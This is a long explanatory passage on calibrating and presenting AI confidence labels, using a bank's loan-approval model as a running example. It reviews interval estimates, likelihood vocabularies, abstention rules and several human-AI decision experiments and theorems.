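The repayment rate in a band is an estimate, and the bank should know how far off it could be. The Wilson interval is a good way to find out. It contains every possible rate *p* for which the observed share is within 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of *p*, where *n* is the number of cases. In about 95% of samples, the interval includes the true rate. A simpler formula uses the observed share in place of *p* under the square root, but it is unreliable when that share is near 0% or 100%. If 40 of 40 borrowers repaid, the simpler formula would give an interval of 100% to 100%,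 whereas the Wilson interval runs from 91% to 100%.

The next table compares the bank's 1,000 loans with a sample a tenth of the size and the same repayment rates.

| Band | Share repaid | 95% interval from 1,000 loans | 95% interval from 100 loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 85% | 81–88% | 71–93% |
| Medium | 70% | 65–75% | 52–83% |
| Low | 57% | 51–62% | 39–73% |

The bank can be fairly sure that its high band is above the break-even probability of 0.75 if 340 of 400 loans are repaid, but not if 34 of 40 are, because the interval then starts at 71%. All three bands' intervals overlap in the smaller sample, so the bank can't be sure that medium is better than low either. Ruling out 75% takes about 73 loans if the observed rate is 85%, and about 290 if it is 80%. Each additional band leaves fewer cases for the others, which is a reason to start with two or three.

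These intervals account only for chance. If the bank used the same loans to fit the correction or choose the cut-offs, the repayment rates will also look somewhat better than they would on new loans. A cut-off calculated from the costs is less prone to this bias because the bank doesn't choose it by looking at the outcomes.

After release, the bank can compare the actual repayment rate in each band with the rate promised for it. Suppose 110 new loans in the high band now have known outcomes, and borrowers repaid 85 of them. At a repayment rate of 85%, the bank would have expected 93.5 repayments. The standard deviation is √(110 × 0.85 × 0.15) = 3.7, so the result is about 2.3 standard deviations too low. If the true rate were still 85%, a result this low or lower would occur about one time in fifty.

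That is good evidence of a problem but not proof, because the promised 85% also came from a sample. Compared directly, the two batches' repayment rates differ by about 1.9 standard deviations. The new loans earned 10 units instead of the expected 44, and their repayment rate of 77% has an interval of 69% to 84%, so the band's true rate could be above or below break-even. The bank should stop printing "85%", look for a cause such as a new kind of applicant, and watch the next batch closely. But if it checked a band every month and raised an alarm at two standard deviations, it would have roughly a one-in-four chance of a false alarm each year.

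### What the words mean

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, note that researchers disagree on the ranges for high, medium and low confidence. One earlier study treated 75% as high and another as medium. Fregosi and colleagues used words in their experiment, partly because people may interpret the same percentage differently. But a reader who sees only "high" can't tell which range the builder meant, so the word needs a number beside it.

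Two large organizations have assigned percentage ranges to terms for likelihood. *Analytic Standards* (ODNI, 2015), known as Directive 203, defines seven such terms for US intelligence analysts, whose agencies ODNI oversees. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives a similar list for the IPCC, the UN climate panel. The two lists give different ranges for some of the same words.

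| Term | Directive 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance / about as likely as not | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |

A borrower in the bank's high band, with an 85% chance of repaying, is "very likely" to repay under Directive 203 but only "likely" to under the IPCC's scale. A borrower in the low band, with a 57% chance, is "likely" to repay under Directive 203 but "about as likely as not" to under the IPCC's scale. An officer could therefore read two correct descriptions of the same applicant, "low confidence" and "likely to repay".

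Neither organization uses "confidence" for these probabilities. Under Directive 203, an analyst's confidence may rest on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. For the IPCC, confidence depends on how strong and consistent the evidence is, and Mastrandrea and colleagues say that it "should not be interpreted probabilistically". IPCC authors normally state a likelihood only if their confidence is high or very high. The IPCC kept this approach for its Sixth Assessment Report.

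People mix up confidence and likelihood even with written rules. A research note from the National Intelligence University reports that Directive 203 was hard to apply because it didn't define confidence levels, so analysts and agencies used the term inconsistently. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, asked IPCC authors what range of probabilities they understood by terms such as "likely". The ranges were wider when the term came with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence", although the official range is the same. The paper also cites interviews in which some authors treated confidence and likelihood as interchangeable.

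A single AI label can cause the same confusion. Suppose 34 of the bank's 40 past loans to restaurants were repaid, as were 340 of its 400 loans to salaried and self-employed people. The likelihood of repayment is 85% in both cases, but the evidence for the restaurants is much weaker. If the bank responds by marking restaurant loans "low confidence", the officer can't distinguish them from loans with a well-measured 57% chance of repayment. The officer should refuse a loan with a well-measured 57% chance, but look for more information about a restaurant. The bank should therefore use the band only for the likelihood and print the number of past cases next to it.

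### Declining to recommend

The system should return "no recommendation" when the evidence is too weak for any band, as might happen when an applicant is of a kind missing from the calibration set or the application lacks an essential figure. This is different from reporting a 50% chance, which is a definite claim about frequency. The bank can make that claim about the bottom row of its table because it has seen 100 such loans. Mastrandrea and colleagues make the same distinction when they tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

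The software needs a safe default for types of question that have no cut-off. Khan and Misri's program declines to answer these questions and sends them to a person, so if a developer forgets to set a cut-off, the answers don't all pass through unchecked.

A system may also decline to answer when its confidence is well measured but too low to be useful. The builder can set the cutoff by assigning penalties to wrong answers and to declining. If a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and sending a question to a person has a penalty of 0.1, the system should answer only when its chance of error is below 10%. In Khan and Misri's test, this rule gave an average penalty of 0.103 per question with uncorrected confidence figures, slightly worse than the 0.100 from sending every question to a person. With corrected figures, the average was 0.090.

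*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes telling language models the penalty for a wrong answer. A test's instructions would state a confidence target *t* and explain that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above *t*. At a target of 0.75, the penalty is 3 (the paper mistakenly gives 2), which matches the stakes for the bank's loans. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model would get its best score on those nine by always guessing.

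*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a method for training a model to answer or decline according to the confidence target in its prompt, without a separate rule for turning confidence into a decision. It notes that models trained with an earlier method had not learned to behave differently for different targets. With a separate rule, however, a bank's auditor can see the corrected confidence figure and the cut-off for each loan.

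In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied 461,818 women in the German breast screening programme. The AI software classified 56.7% of the examinations as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious, and left the other 42% or so unclassified. Radiologists read every examination, and the software alerted them to a highly suspicious one only if they had first judged it unsuspicious.

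With the software, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back about the same share of women for further tests. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so this comparison depends on statistical adjustment. It also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from leaving the uncertain cases unclassified.

Anyone who reports the accuracy of such a system should also report how often it declines to give a recommendation. If the bank's model gave recommendations only for the 400 loans in the high band, its accuracy would rise from 72% to 85%, although it would have no more information about any borrower.

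### A definition to print beside the label

For the high band, the bank could print this:

> High confidence means the borrower has a corrected chance of at least 75% of repaying in full. Of 400 past loans in this band, borrowers repaid 340 (85%, with a 95% interval of 81% to 88%). Self-employed borrowers repaid 148 of 200 (74%), so we recommend a full review of their applications. We recommend approving other applications unless you know something important that the model does not use. These figures come from loans the bank granted, and you cannot know from them whether this applicant will repay.

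The definition includes the event, the range, the number of past cases and what the officer should do. The bank should also add the model version and the date of the last check.

"No recommendation" needs a definition too, since an officer could easily take it for a warning about the applicant:

> The model made no recommendation because the bank has too few past loans like this one or the application lacks information the model needs. Assess the application as you would without the model. The lack of a recommendation doesn't count for or against the applicant.

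## How people use confidence labels

A confidence label is useful only if officers respond differently to "high" and "low". In experiments, people usually do, but their decisions improve less reliably, because improvement also depends on how well the label separates right recommendations from wrong ones and on how good people's own judgment is.

### When people follow the label but do no better

An early test, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), had 72 people predict whether someone in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000, based on eight facts such as age and occupation. Each participant practiced on 20 cases and then judged 40 more, with feedback after every case. They answered on their own first and then chose between their answer and the AI's. Half also saw the AI's confidence, given as the number of times out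 of ten it was right about similar people.

Participants who saw no confidence figure accepted the AI's answer about equally often at every confidence level. Those who saw one switched to the AI's answer much more often when the figure was above 80%. This held even for participants who had to decide whether to hand over the case before seeing the AI's answer. But showing the figure didn't detectably improve the accuracy of final answers.

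The likely reason is that the confidence figure rarely changed which choice was better. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every confidence level, though its lead was smaller at the low ones. Unless participants could tell which of their own answers were likely to be right, they would have done best to take the AI's answer every time. In the loan example, the figure does change which choice is better, because the break-even probability of 0.75 lies between the 85% and 70% rows.

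Zhang and colleagues suggest that confidence figures would help more if people knew things that the AI didn't. They tested this by withholding marital status from the AI for half the participants and telling those participants about it, but this made no significant difference. The AI was almost as accurate without marital status, so knowing it gave people little advantage. The study also had only nine people in each of its eight conditions and could easily have missed a modest gain. Doctors may have more knowledge of their own to add. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a paper on question answering, cites medical research in which AI assistance led to more accurate diagnoses when it included confidence scores.

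### Overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of information a system could give people about its reliability. With practice and feedback, 272 participants judged whether particular Californians earned more than $80,000. The AI was right on 80% of the 40 cases that counted.

| What participants saw | Right answers |
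|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's recommendation | 79.0% |
| Recommendation, after a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Recommendation and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Recommendation, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

To calculate the AI's accuracy on similar people, the researchers trained a decision tree on cases where the AI had been right and cases where it had been wrong. The tree grouped people by their characteristics, and participants saw how often the AI had been right within the relevant group.

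Stating the overall accuracy did not significantly improve decisions. Like the constant 72% forecast, the 80% figure was the same for every case, so it couldn't help anyone decide which recommendations to reject. Stating it raised participants' odds of following the AI by about a third, whether the AI was right or wrong, although the rise for wrong recommendations could be due to chance.

Participants who saw either the AI's confidence for the specific case or its accuracy on similar people did significantly better than those who had no AI. The evidence that either figure improves on a plain recommendation is weaker. Showing confidence added 3.5 points, with a margin of error of roughly 3.4, and showing accuracy on similar people added 2.5 points, which could be chance.

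The next table shows how each figure changed the odds that participants would follow the AI, compared with showing the recommendation alone. A value of 2 means the odds doubled. A "high" figure is above the AI's overall accuracy of 80%.

| Figure shown | AI right | AI wrong, low figure | AI wrong, high figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 2.1 | 0.61 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy on similar people | 2.2 | 0.55 | 1.9 |

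Both figures helped participants reject wrong recommendations when the figure was low, but made them more likely to accept wrong ones when it was high. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), an article for doctors whose authors include the same researchers, describes accuracy on similar cases as "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". The original results don't support a claim that strong. In those cases, people who saw accuracy on similar cases followed the AI more often than people who saw only the recommendation, and somewhat less often than people who saw the confidence figure, but the second difference was not significant.

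The two figures have much in common, since a corrected confidence figure is also based on results from similar past cases. The bank's printed definition gives officers both figures.

### Labels that track correctness

Fregosi and colleagues tested confidence labels written as words rather than numbers. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice labelled high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the advice to be right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone had been right about 26% of the time.

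An answer counted as calibrated if it was right and had a high confidence label, or wrong and had a low one. Eight answers were calibrated, seven had the opposite combination, and the other five had a medium label. The advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points (95% interval 18 to 23) when the label fitted the answer, but by only 2 points (0 to 4) when it did not.

The paper measures over-reliance among people who started with the right answer and then received wrong advice. It compares the odds of giving up the right answer with the odds of keeping it. It measures under-reliance among people who started with a wrong answer and then received right advice, comparing the odds of ending up wrong with the odds of ending up right. Both measures are ratios of odds, so a value below 1 means that the better response was more common, and 0.14 doesn't mean 14%.

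| Answers | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Label fits | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Label doesn't fit | 0.46 | 6.29 |
| High label | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium label | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low label | 0.14 | 5.96 |

When the label was misfitting, meaning that wrong advice was marked high or right advice was marked low, people gave up right answers more readily and usually failed to take right advice. The lower rows show that participants tended to accept advice marked high and reject advice marked low, so they did well when the labels happened to be correct. The over-reliance figure is 0.46 in both rows because wrong advice with a misfitting label is the same as wrong advice marked high. People mostly rejected right advice when it was marked low.

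They also judged the system partly by how confident it sounded. On a four-point scale of usefulness, they rated highly confident advice 2.48 on average and low-confidence advice 1.87. The difference between fitting labels (2.21) and misfitting labels (2.09) was much smaller. A bank that surveyed its officers about a label would probably learn more about how confident the label sounds than about whether it is right.

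### What the puzzle experiment measured

Calibration is a property of a group of answers, not of a single one. Answers labeled 85% confident are calibrated if 15% of them are wrong, but Fregosi and colleagues would count each of those wrong answers as miscalibrated.

The bank's high band contains 340 repaid loans and 60 defaults, and its low band contains 170 repaid loans and 130 defaults. If the bank printed the correct repayment rate on each band, both labels would be perfectly calibrated on these loans. By the puzzle experiment's definition, however, the 60 defaults in the high band and the 170 repaid loans in the low band would be miscalibrated, a total of 230 of the 700 loans, or about a third.

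The experiment therefore shows that labels are useful when they track correctness, which is closer to discrimination than to calibration. The exact sizes of the gains are uncertain because the fitting and misfitting labels appeared on different puzzles and everyone saw the puzzles in the same order. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend "probabilistic calibration" for future experiments.

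Li and Steyvers (2025) test discrimination more cleanly in *Beyond Accuracy*. They showed 110 people short animations of colored dots and asked which color was most common. After answering, participants saw an AI's answer with a confidence figure and could change their own answer before learning the right one. Each participant worked with one of five simulated AIs, which differed in accuracy and in discrimination (AUROC).

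| AI's accuracy | AUROC of its confidence | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

Better discrimination raised people's final accuracy from 67% to 78% when the AI's accuracy was held at 66%. The AI in the last row was right only 55% of the time, but people did better with it than with any of the first three AIs because they could take its answers when its confidence was high and use their own when it was low.

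Most of this gain came at levels of discrimination that few real systems reach. The bank's model scores 0.66, and the model that rated open conjectures scored 0.71. Between 0.50 and 0.76, people's final accuracy rose by only 2 points, although the 0.76 group had started 2 points lower. With just over 20 people in each group, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. A bank should therefore expect a much smaller benefit from its own labels than the bottom rows show.

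### Does calibration itself change decisions?

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, came closer to testing calibration as a frequency. They asked 126 people to identify the city in each photo as New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People alone were right about 65% of the time, and the simulated AI was right 70% of the time. The AI's confidence figures averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for a third, with each figure within 15 points of the group's average.

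After ten practice photos without feedback, only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI recognized that it was overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognized that it was underconfident. Most thought the AI's confidence was about right. In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during practice. The table shows how many percentage points the AI's advice added to accuracy on the 30 photos after practice.

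| Average confidence of the AI | Gain, no warning | Gain, warning and practice feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| 70% (calibrated on average) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| 80% (overconfident) | 7.2 | 8.0 |

Calibrated figures produced clearly larger gains in both experiments. The warnings helped people recognize the miscalibration, and about three-quarters now did. With the overconfident AI, the over-reliance rate fell from 41% to 32%, but the under-reliance rate rose from 73% to 80%, so decisions were no better overall. People who learned that the AI's confidence was wrong also lost trust in its answers, even though these were as accurate as before. A bank shouldn't expect a warning such as "this model tends to be overconfident" to improve decisions as much as correcting the confidence figures would.

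This experiment matched only the AI's average confidence to its accuracy, which is possible even if the AI reports the same confidence every time. The result is good evidence against a general 10-point shift in confidence, but it doesn't show how much people benefit when each figure is right.

Nizri and colleagues got a less encouraging result with real neural networks. In one task, 150 people saw 20 rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acting as loan officers rated their willingness to approve each of 20 loans, then saw the predicted chance of repayment and could revise their rating. After each case they learned what had happened.

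The researchers corrected the forecasts with isotonic regression, which cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 8.9 points to 0.8 for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. Calibration alone barely changed the correlation between each participant's ratings and the forecasts. The correlation was slightly higher for rain and slightly lower for loans.

Correlation is a poor measure of whether calibration helps, however, because it measures how closely people's actions follow the figures, not whether they act at the right level. Suppose the bank's officer approves every loan with a displayed figure above 0.75. The correlation between figure and approval is 0.90 with the raw figures and 0.88 with the corrected ones, but the bank earns 100 units with the raw figures and 160 with the corrected ones. Judged by correlation, the correction would look slightly harmful. Nizri and colleagues' finding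 is therefore weak evidence against calibration, though it does show that correcting the figures didn't make people follow them more closely.

### Adjusting the figure for human perception

People tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, describes this with a formula for the weight *w* that people give to a stated probability *p*:

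*w* = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ).

There is no distortion at γ = 1, and it gets stronger as γ gets smaller. Nizri and colleagues used 0.71, an estimate for Americans from an international survey. With this value, people treat a stated 85% as if it were about 73%, and a stated 10% as if it were about 17%.

The researchers reversed the formula to work out what figure to display so that people would perceive the true one. An exact reversal displays a true 85% as 94% and a true 70% as 82%. The researchers used an approximation that gives higher figures, about 98% and 85%. They compared five versions of the forecasts: raw, calibrated, raw with the adjustment, calibrated with the adjustment, and a control with adjusted figures but random outcomes.

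Forecasts that were both calibrated and adjusted correlated most strongly with people's actions in both tasks. For rain, they did significantly better than every other version. For loans, they did not significantly beat the raw forecasts with the same adjustment, so the contribution of calibration is uncertain there. Participants said they trusted the four genuine versions about equally and the control least, so asking officers whether they trust a forecast is evidently a poor way to find out how they use it.

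Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, measured accuracy instead. Their participants identified the period of a painting or the city in a photo, detected sarcasm, or guessed someone's income. The researchers used earlier participants' responses to model when people change their minds, then used that model to choose how much to exaggerate the advice's confidence. Their formula stretches the log-odds and adds a constant, which sets a minimum confidence (73% if the constant is 1).

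Exaggerating the confidence shown with the advice improved people's final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with British participants, it raised accuracy by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 on cities. The gains were largest where the advice was much more accurate than people working alone. On paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time and people alone were right 64% of the time, so almost anything that made them follow the advice more often would have helped.

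This probably explains why overstated confidence helped here but did harm in Li and colleagues' city-photo experiment. The AI in that experiment was only about 5 points more accurate than the people using it, so they had less to gain from following it more often.

The argument for displaying an adjusted figure is that people should end up with the right impression. An officer who is shown the true figure of 85% but treats it as 73% will refuse a profitable loan, because 73% is below the break-even probability. Vodrahalli and colleagues compare exaggeration to a nudge that helps people absorb what a probability means.

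But people distort probabilities by different amounts, and an officer who compares the figure with a written cut-off may not distort it at all. If the bank displayed 82% for the loans that are repaid 70% of the time, that officer would approve them and lose the bank 60 units. The adjustment would bring back the error that recalibration was meant to remove. An auditor would also find that the displayed figure doesn't match the repayment record printed beside it.

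Exaggeration may also stop working once people see results. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave no feedback on individual questions and assumed people's responses would stay the same. A loan officer who sees that loans labeled "82%" default three times in ten may start to discount every figure, and the bank would then have to exaggerate more to get the same effect.

Li and colleagues warn that whoever controls the displayed figure could use it to push people into choices that harm them. For example, a lender that earns fees on new loans would have a conflict of interest when judging whether its officers need encouragement to approve them. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their AI "can mislead the user" and don't yet consider the method suitable for practical use.

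The case against adjusted figures is stronger, at least for decisions with serious consequences. If officers are too cautious with a loan labeled 85%, the bank can show the true figure alongside the action it recommends, as its printed definition does. None of these experiments compared this approach with adjusting the figure, so the bank would need to test whether it works as well.

Hedged wording is not a reliable alternative. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedging made people less likely to accept answers but didn't make their decisions more accurate.

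### Learning from feedback

People can also learn to correct for a misleading confidence figure themselves. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people 50 animations of colored dots, each with an AI's answer and confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was right, then immediately learned whether it was. Unknown to them, every color had the same number of dots, so they could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

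The AI was right half the time in every condition. The best rule was to accept answers with more than 50% confidence from a standard AI, more than 75% from an overconfident one, and more than 25% from an underconfident one. In the fourth condition, the confidence scale was reversed, so low confidence was a sign of a right answer.

| AI's confidence | Right in the first 10 trials | Right in the last 10 trials |
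|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

With the overconfident AI, people at first accepted 62% of its wrong answers, but by the end they accepted only 19%. The reversed scale was much harder, and with it 44% of participants still had an accuracy of 60% or less over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions. Reversed scales occur in practice, as with three of the language models in Lee's test.

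Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a formula of the same form as Platt scaling:

perceived log-odds = *b* + *w* × stated log-odds.

Here *b* is a person's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how strongly the person responds to its confidence. At the start, *b* averaged about 0.60 and *w* about 0.69, so participants took a stated 50% to mean about 65%. After each answer, both values change in proportion to the person's error.

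Suppose the overconfident AI gives an answer with 90% confidence. The stated log-odds are 2.20, so the perceived log-odds are 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, a probability of about 0.89. If the answer is wrong, the error is −0.89. The estimated learning rate for trust after this AI's wrong answers was 0.46, so *b* falls by 0.46 × 0.89 = 0.41, from 0.60 to 0.19. The person would now take a stated 50% to mean about 55%. Over the 50 trials, the average *b* for the overconfident AI fell from 0.62 to −1.9.

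For the reversed scale, *w* has to become negative. The people who failed to learn had an average *w* of about zero by the end, so they had stopped using the confidence figure without learning to reverse it. A developer could reverse the scale for everyone by fitting a curve with a negative slope.

### Whether workplaces give this feedback

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites an experiment in which the accuracy people observed affected their acceptance of advice more than stated confidence did. But few workplaces give feedback as quickly and completely as the dots experiment. A programmer can test within minutes whether the AI's code works, while a loan officer may wait three years for an outcome, by which time the bank may have replaced the model.

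The dots experiment also made the pattern unusually easy to see. Someone who knew the best cut-off could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time. In the loan example, the officer has to notice that loans marked 85% are repaid only 70% of the time. Even with perfect records, the officer would need about 50 finished loans with that label for an 80% chance of detecting the difference statistically. An officer working from memory would probably need more, and could draw the wrong lesson from a few memorable defaults.

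Loan officers also get one-sided feedback, because refused loans have no outcomes. They will eventually see the defaults if they trust high labels too much, but may never discover that they relied too heavily on low ones.

The bank could give its officers better feedback by showing them 50 past applications with the label, asking for a decision, and then revealing whether the borrower repaid. Li and Steyvers's results suggest that people can learn a good deal from 50 cases, although loans are much less predictable than the simulated AI. In the city-photo experiment, ten practice photos with feedback and a warning were not enough to improve decisions. The files should include some low-band loans, which the bank has because it granted all 1,000.

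Officers' experience with confidence labels can become harmful when the bank changes the scale. Suppose an officer has worked with the raw figures for years and knows that loans marked 85% are usually unprofitable. The bank then corrects the figures, so loans that used to be marked 95% are now marked 85%. If the officer keeps refusing loans marked 85%, the bank loses the 160 units it would have earned on its best borrowers. The bank should tell officers when the scale changes and give them new practice cases before they use it.

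## Combining the system's confidence with the decision-maker's own

A loan officer who has read an application has to combine their own confidence in the loan with the system's figure. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved that an officer who does this in the obvious way, trusting a loan more when either one is higher, can miss the best decisions even when the system's figures are perfectly calibrated. They were trying to explain results like those of Vodrahalli and colleagues, whose participants decided better with exaggerated figures.

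### When two good signals conflict

Suppose the bank's officers had noted whether they felt confident or doubtful about each of the 1,000 loans before seeing the system's figure. The system's corrected figures are 85% for the high band, 70% for the medium band and an average of 57% for the low band.

| Band | Officer | Loans | Repaid | Share repaid | Result if approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
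| High | Confident | 350 | 300 | 86% | +150 |
| High | Doubtful | 50 | 40 | 80% | +10 |
| Medium | Confident | 240 | 156 | 65% | −96 |
| Medium | Doubtful | 60 | 54 | 90% | +36 |
| Low | Confident | 50 | 32 | 64% | −22 |
| Low | Doubtful | 250 | 138 | 55% | −198 |

In the medium band, borrowers repaid 210 of the 300 loans, so the system's 70% is correct. The officers' opinions are informative too. Across all bands, borrowers repaid 76% of the loans that officers felt confident about and 64% of the others.

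With a break-even probability of 0.75, the best rule is to approve the high band and the 60 medium loans that the officers doubted, which earns 196 units. But an officer whose trust in a loan rises with both the system's confidence and their own would not follow this rule. To approve the doubted loans at 70%, this officer would also have to approve the loans at 70% that officers were confident about, which lose 96 units. The officer's best option is to approve only the high band, which earns 160 units.

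The theorem covers decisions between acting and holding back with two possible outcomes, where acting is better if the outcome is good and holding back is better if it is bad. The person's confidence has a few distinct levels, is formed before seeing the system's figure, and is informative overall, as the officers' is. The person also follows a "rational" rule, meaning one that never switches from acting to holding back when both confidences rise and nothing else changes. Under these assumptions, there are infinitely many situations in which the system is perfectly calibrated and every rational rule performs worse than the best possible rule. The theorem doesn't establish how common these situations are.

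Calling this "rational" is debatable. An officer who had the table above and wanted to maximize profit would approve the doubtful medium loans. The obstacle is that officers rarely have such a table, and few would guess what it contains.

### The maximum alignment error

The maximum alignment error measures how badly the two signals can conflict. It compares every pair of groups in which the second group has at least as high a figure from the system and at least as much confidence from the person. If the outcome is good more often in the first group, the difference is an alignment error, and the largest difference is the maximum:

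maximum alignment error = max [*P*(good outcome | *a*, *h*) − *P*(good outcome | *a*′, *h*′)], for *a* ≤ *a*′ and *h* ≤ *h*′,

where *a* is the system's confidence and *h* is the person's. For the loans, it is 0.90 − 0.65 = 0.25, from the two medium groups. If it is zero, the signals are perfectly aligned and some rational rule is also the best rule.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also prove a limit on the loss from following the best rational rule. With the bank's stakes, the limit is the alignment error times (1 + 1.5 × 3), or 0.25 × 5.5 = 1.375 units per loan. This limit isn't useful here because it is more than a loan can earn. The actual loss is 36 units over 1,000 loans, or 0.036 units per loan. An alignment error costs money only if it puts groups on the wrong sides of the break-even point. For example, if the two medium groups had repayment rates of 95% and 80%, the officer should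 approve both anyway.

Like the expected calibration error (ECE), the maximum alignment error depends on how the data are grouped. For one income-guessing task, it was 0.30 in the 2023 paper and 0.67 in a later paper that divided the same data more finely. One small group can also distort it, as with the ECE of the worst group.

### How overlapping information causes this

The pattern in the medium band can arise when the system and the officer rely on the same fact. Suppose both consider how long an applicant has been a customer, and the model gives this too much weight. A long-standing customer with heavy debts and a newcomer with large savings might both get 70%. The figure is too high for the first and too low for the second, but the errors cancel out in the average. The officer also favors long-standing customers, and so is most confident about the loans the model overrated.

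If the model weighted the fact correctly and the officer knew nothing else, both groups would have a repayment rate of 70%. The officer's confidence would then add nothing, although it might feel like a second opinion. But better modeling doesn't always remove the conflict. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that it can occur even when the system's figure is the true frequency given all the data available to the system, because the person may use information that the system lacks.

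In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove a related result for decisions in which all errors are equally bad. Unless it practically always follows the same forecaster, any fixed rule that turns two calibrated forecasts into a yes or no will do worse in some situations than the less accurate of the two forecasters. This happens because a forecast that is calibrated on its own is generally no longer calibrated once the other forecast is known.

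The medium band shows how far off a combined forecast can be. The next table uses the officers' overall repayment rates, 64% and 76%, as their forecasts.

| Officer | Officer's forecast | System's forecast | Average | Combined as if independent | Actual share repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 64% | 70% | 67% | 62% | 90% |
| Confident | 76% | 70% | 73% | 74% | 65% |

The "independent" column assumes that, among loans with the same outcome, the officer's opinion is unrelated to the system's figure. Officers doubted 232 of the 720 repaid loans and 128 of the 280 defaults, so doubt changes the odds of repayment from 0.70/0.30 to

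(0.70/0.30) × (232/720)/(128/280) = 1.64,

a probability of 62%. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, study this method and prove that it does not preserve the person's calibration. They also show that the combined forecast becomes increasingly miscalibrated as the model approaches the best possible one, because the independence assumption then fails. Having software combine the two signals therefore doesn't solve the problem unless the bank has records of both signals and the outcomes.

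Peng and colleagues identify one safe exception, which is to follow one party unless the other is certain. The bank's printed definition comes close to this, but the guarantee requires an officer to know a decisive fact, such as that a payslip was forged, and not just feel very sure.

### Evidence from existing data

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested their theory on 15,063 judgments that other researchers had collected from 471 people. The judgments covered the same four kinds of task that Vodrahalli and colleagues used. People raised their confidence more when the AI's confidence was higher, whatever their starting confidence, which supports the assumption about how people combine the signals.

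The evidence that alignment improves decisions is weaker. People with AI advice had better discrimination (AUROC) than the AI alone only on the city photos, the best-aligned task. They almost equaled the AI on incomes, the worst-aligned task (79.9% against 80.0%), but were further behind it on paintings, a much better aligned task (82.0% against 86.7%). The four tasks differ in too many other ways to show whether alignment improves decisions, and the researchers called for an experiment.

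### The card game

In *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) recruited 703 people to play an online card game, 302 of them only to supply data for a correction. In each of 24 rounds, the game picked a card at random from a pile of 65 red and black cards and showed the player 21 cards from the pile. The player guessed the picked card's color and stated their confidence that it was red, then saw the AI's confidence and could revise both answers.

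The AI's figures were calibrated by design. Each figure appeared with two piles, one redder than the figure implied and the other less red by the same amount. The researchers varied alignment by changing which cards players saw. For example, the AI might give a 54% chance of red for both a pile that was 63% red and one that was 45% red. In the least-aligned group, the cards shown were biased toward black for the first pile and toward red for the second, so players tended to be less confident of red when red was more likely.

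| Cards shown | Maximum alignment error | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn without bias | 0.06 | 5.5 points |
| Biased away from the AI's figure | 0.10 | 9.0 points |
| Biased towards the AI's figure | 0.20 | 3.6 points |
| Biased towards it, with the AI's figure repaired | 0.12 | 3.3 points |

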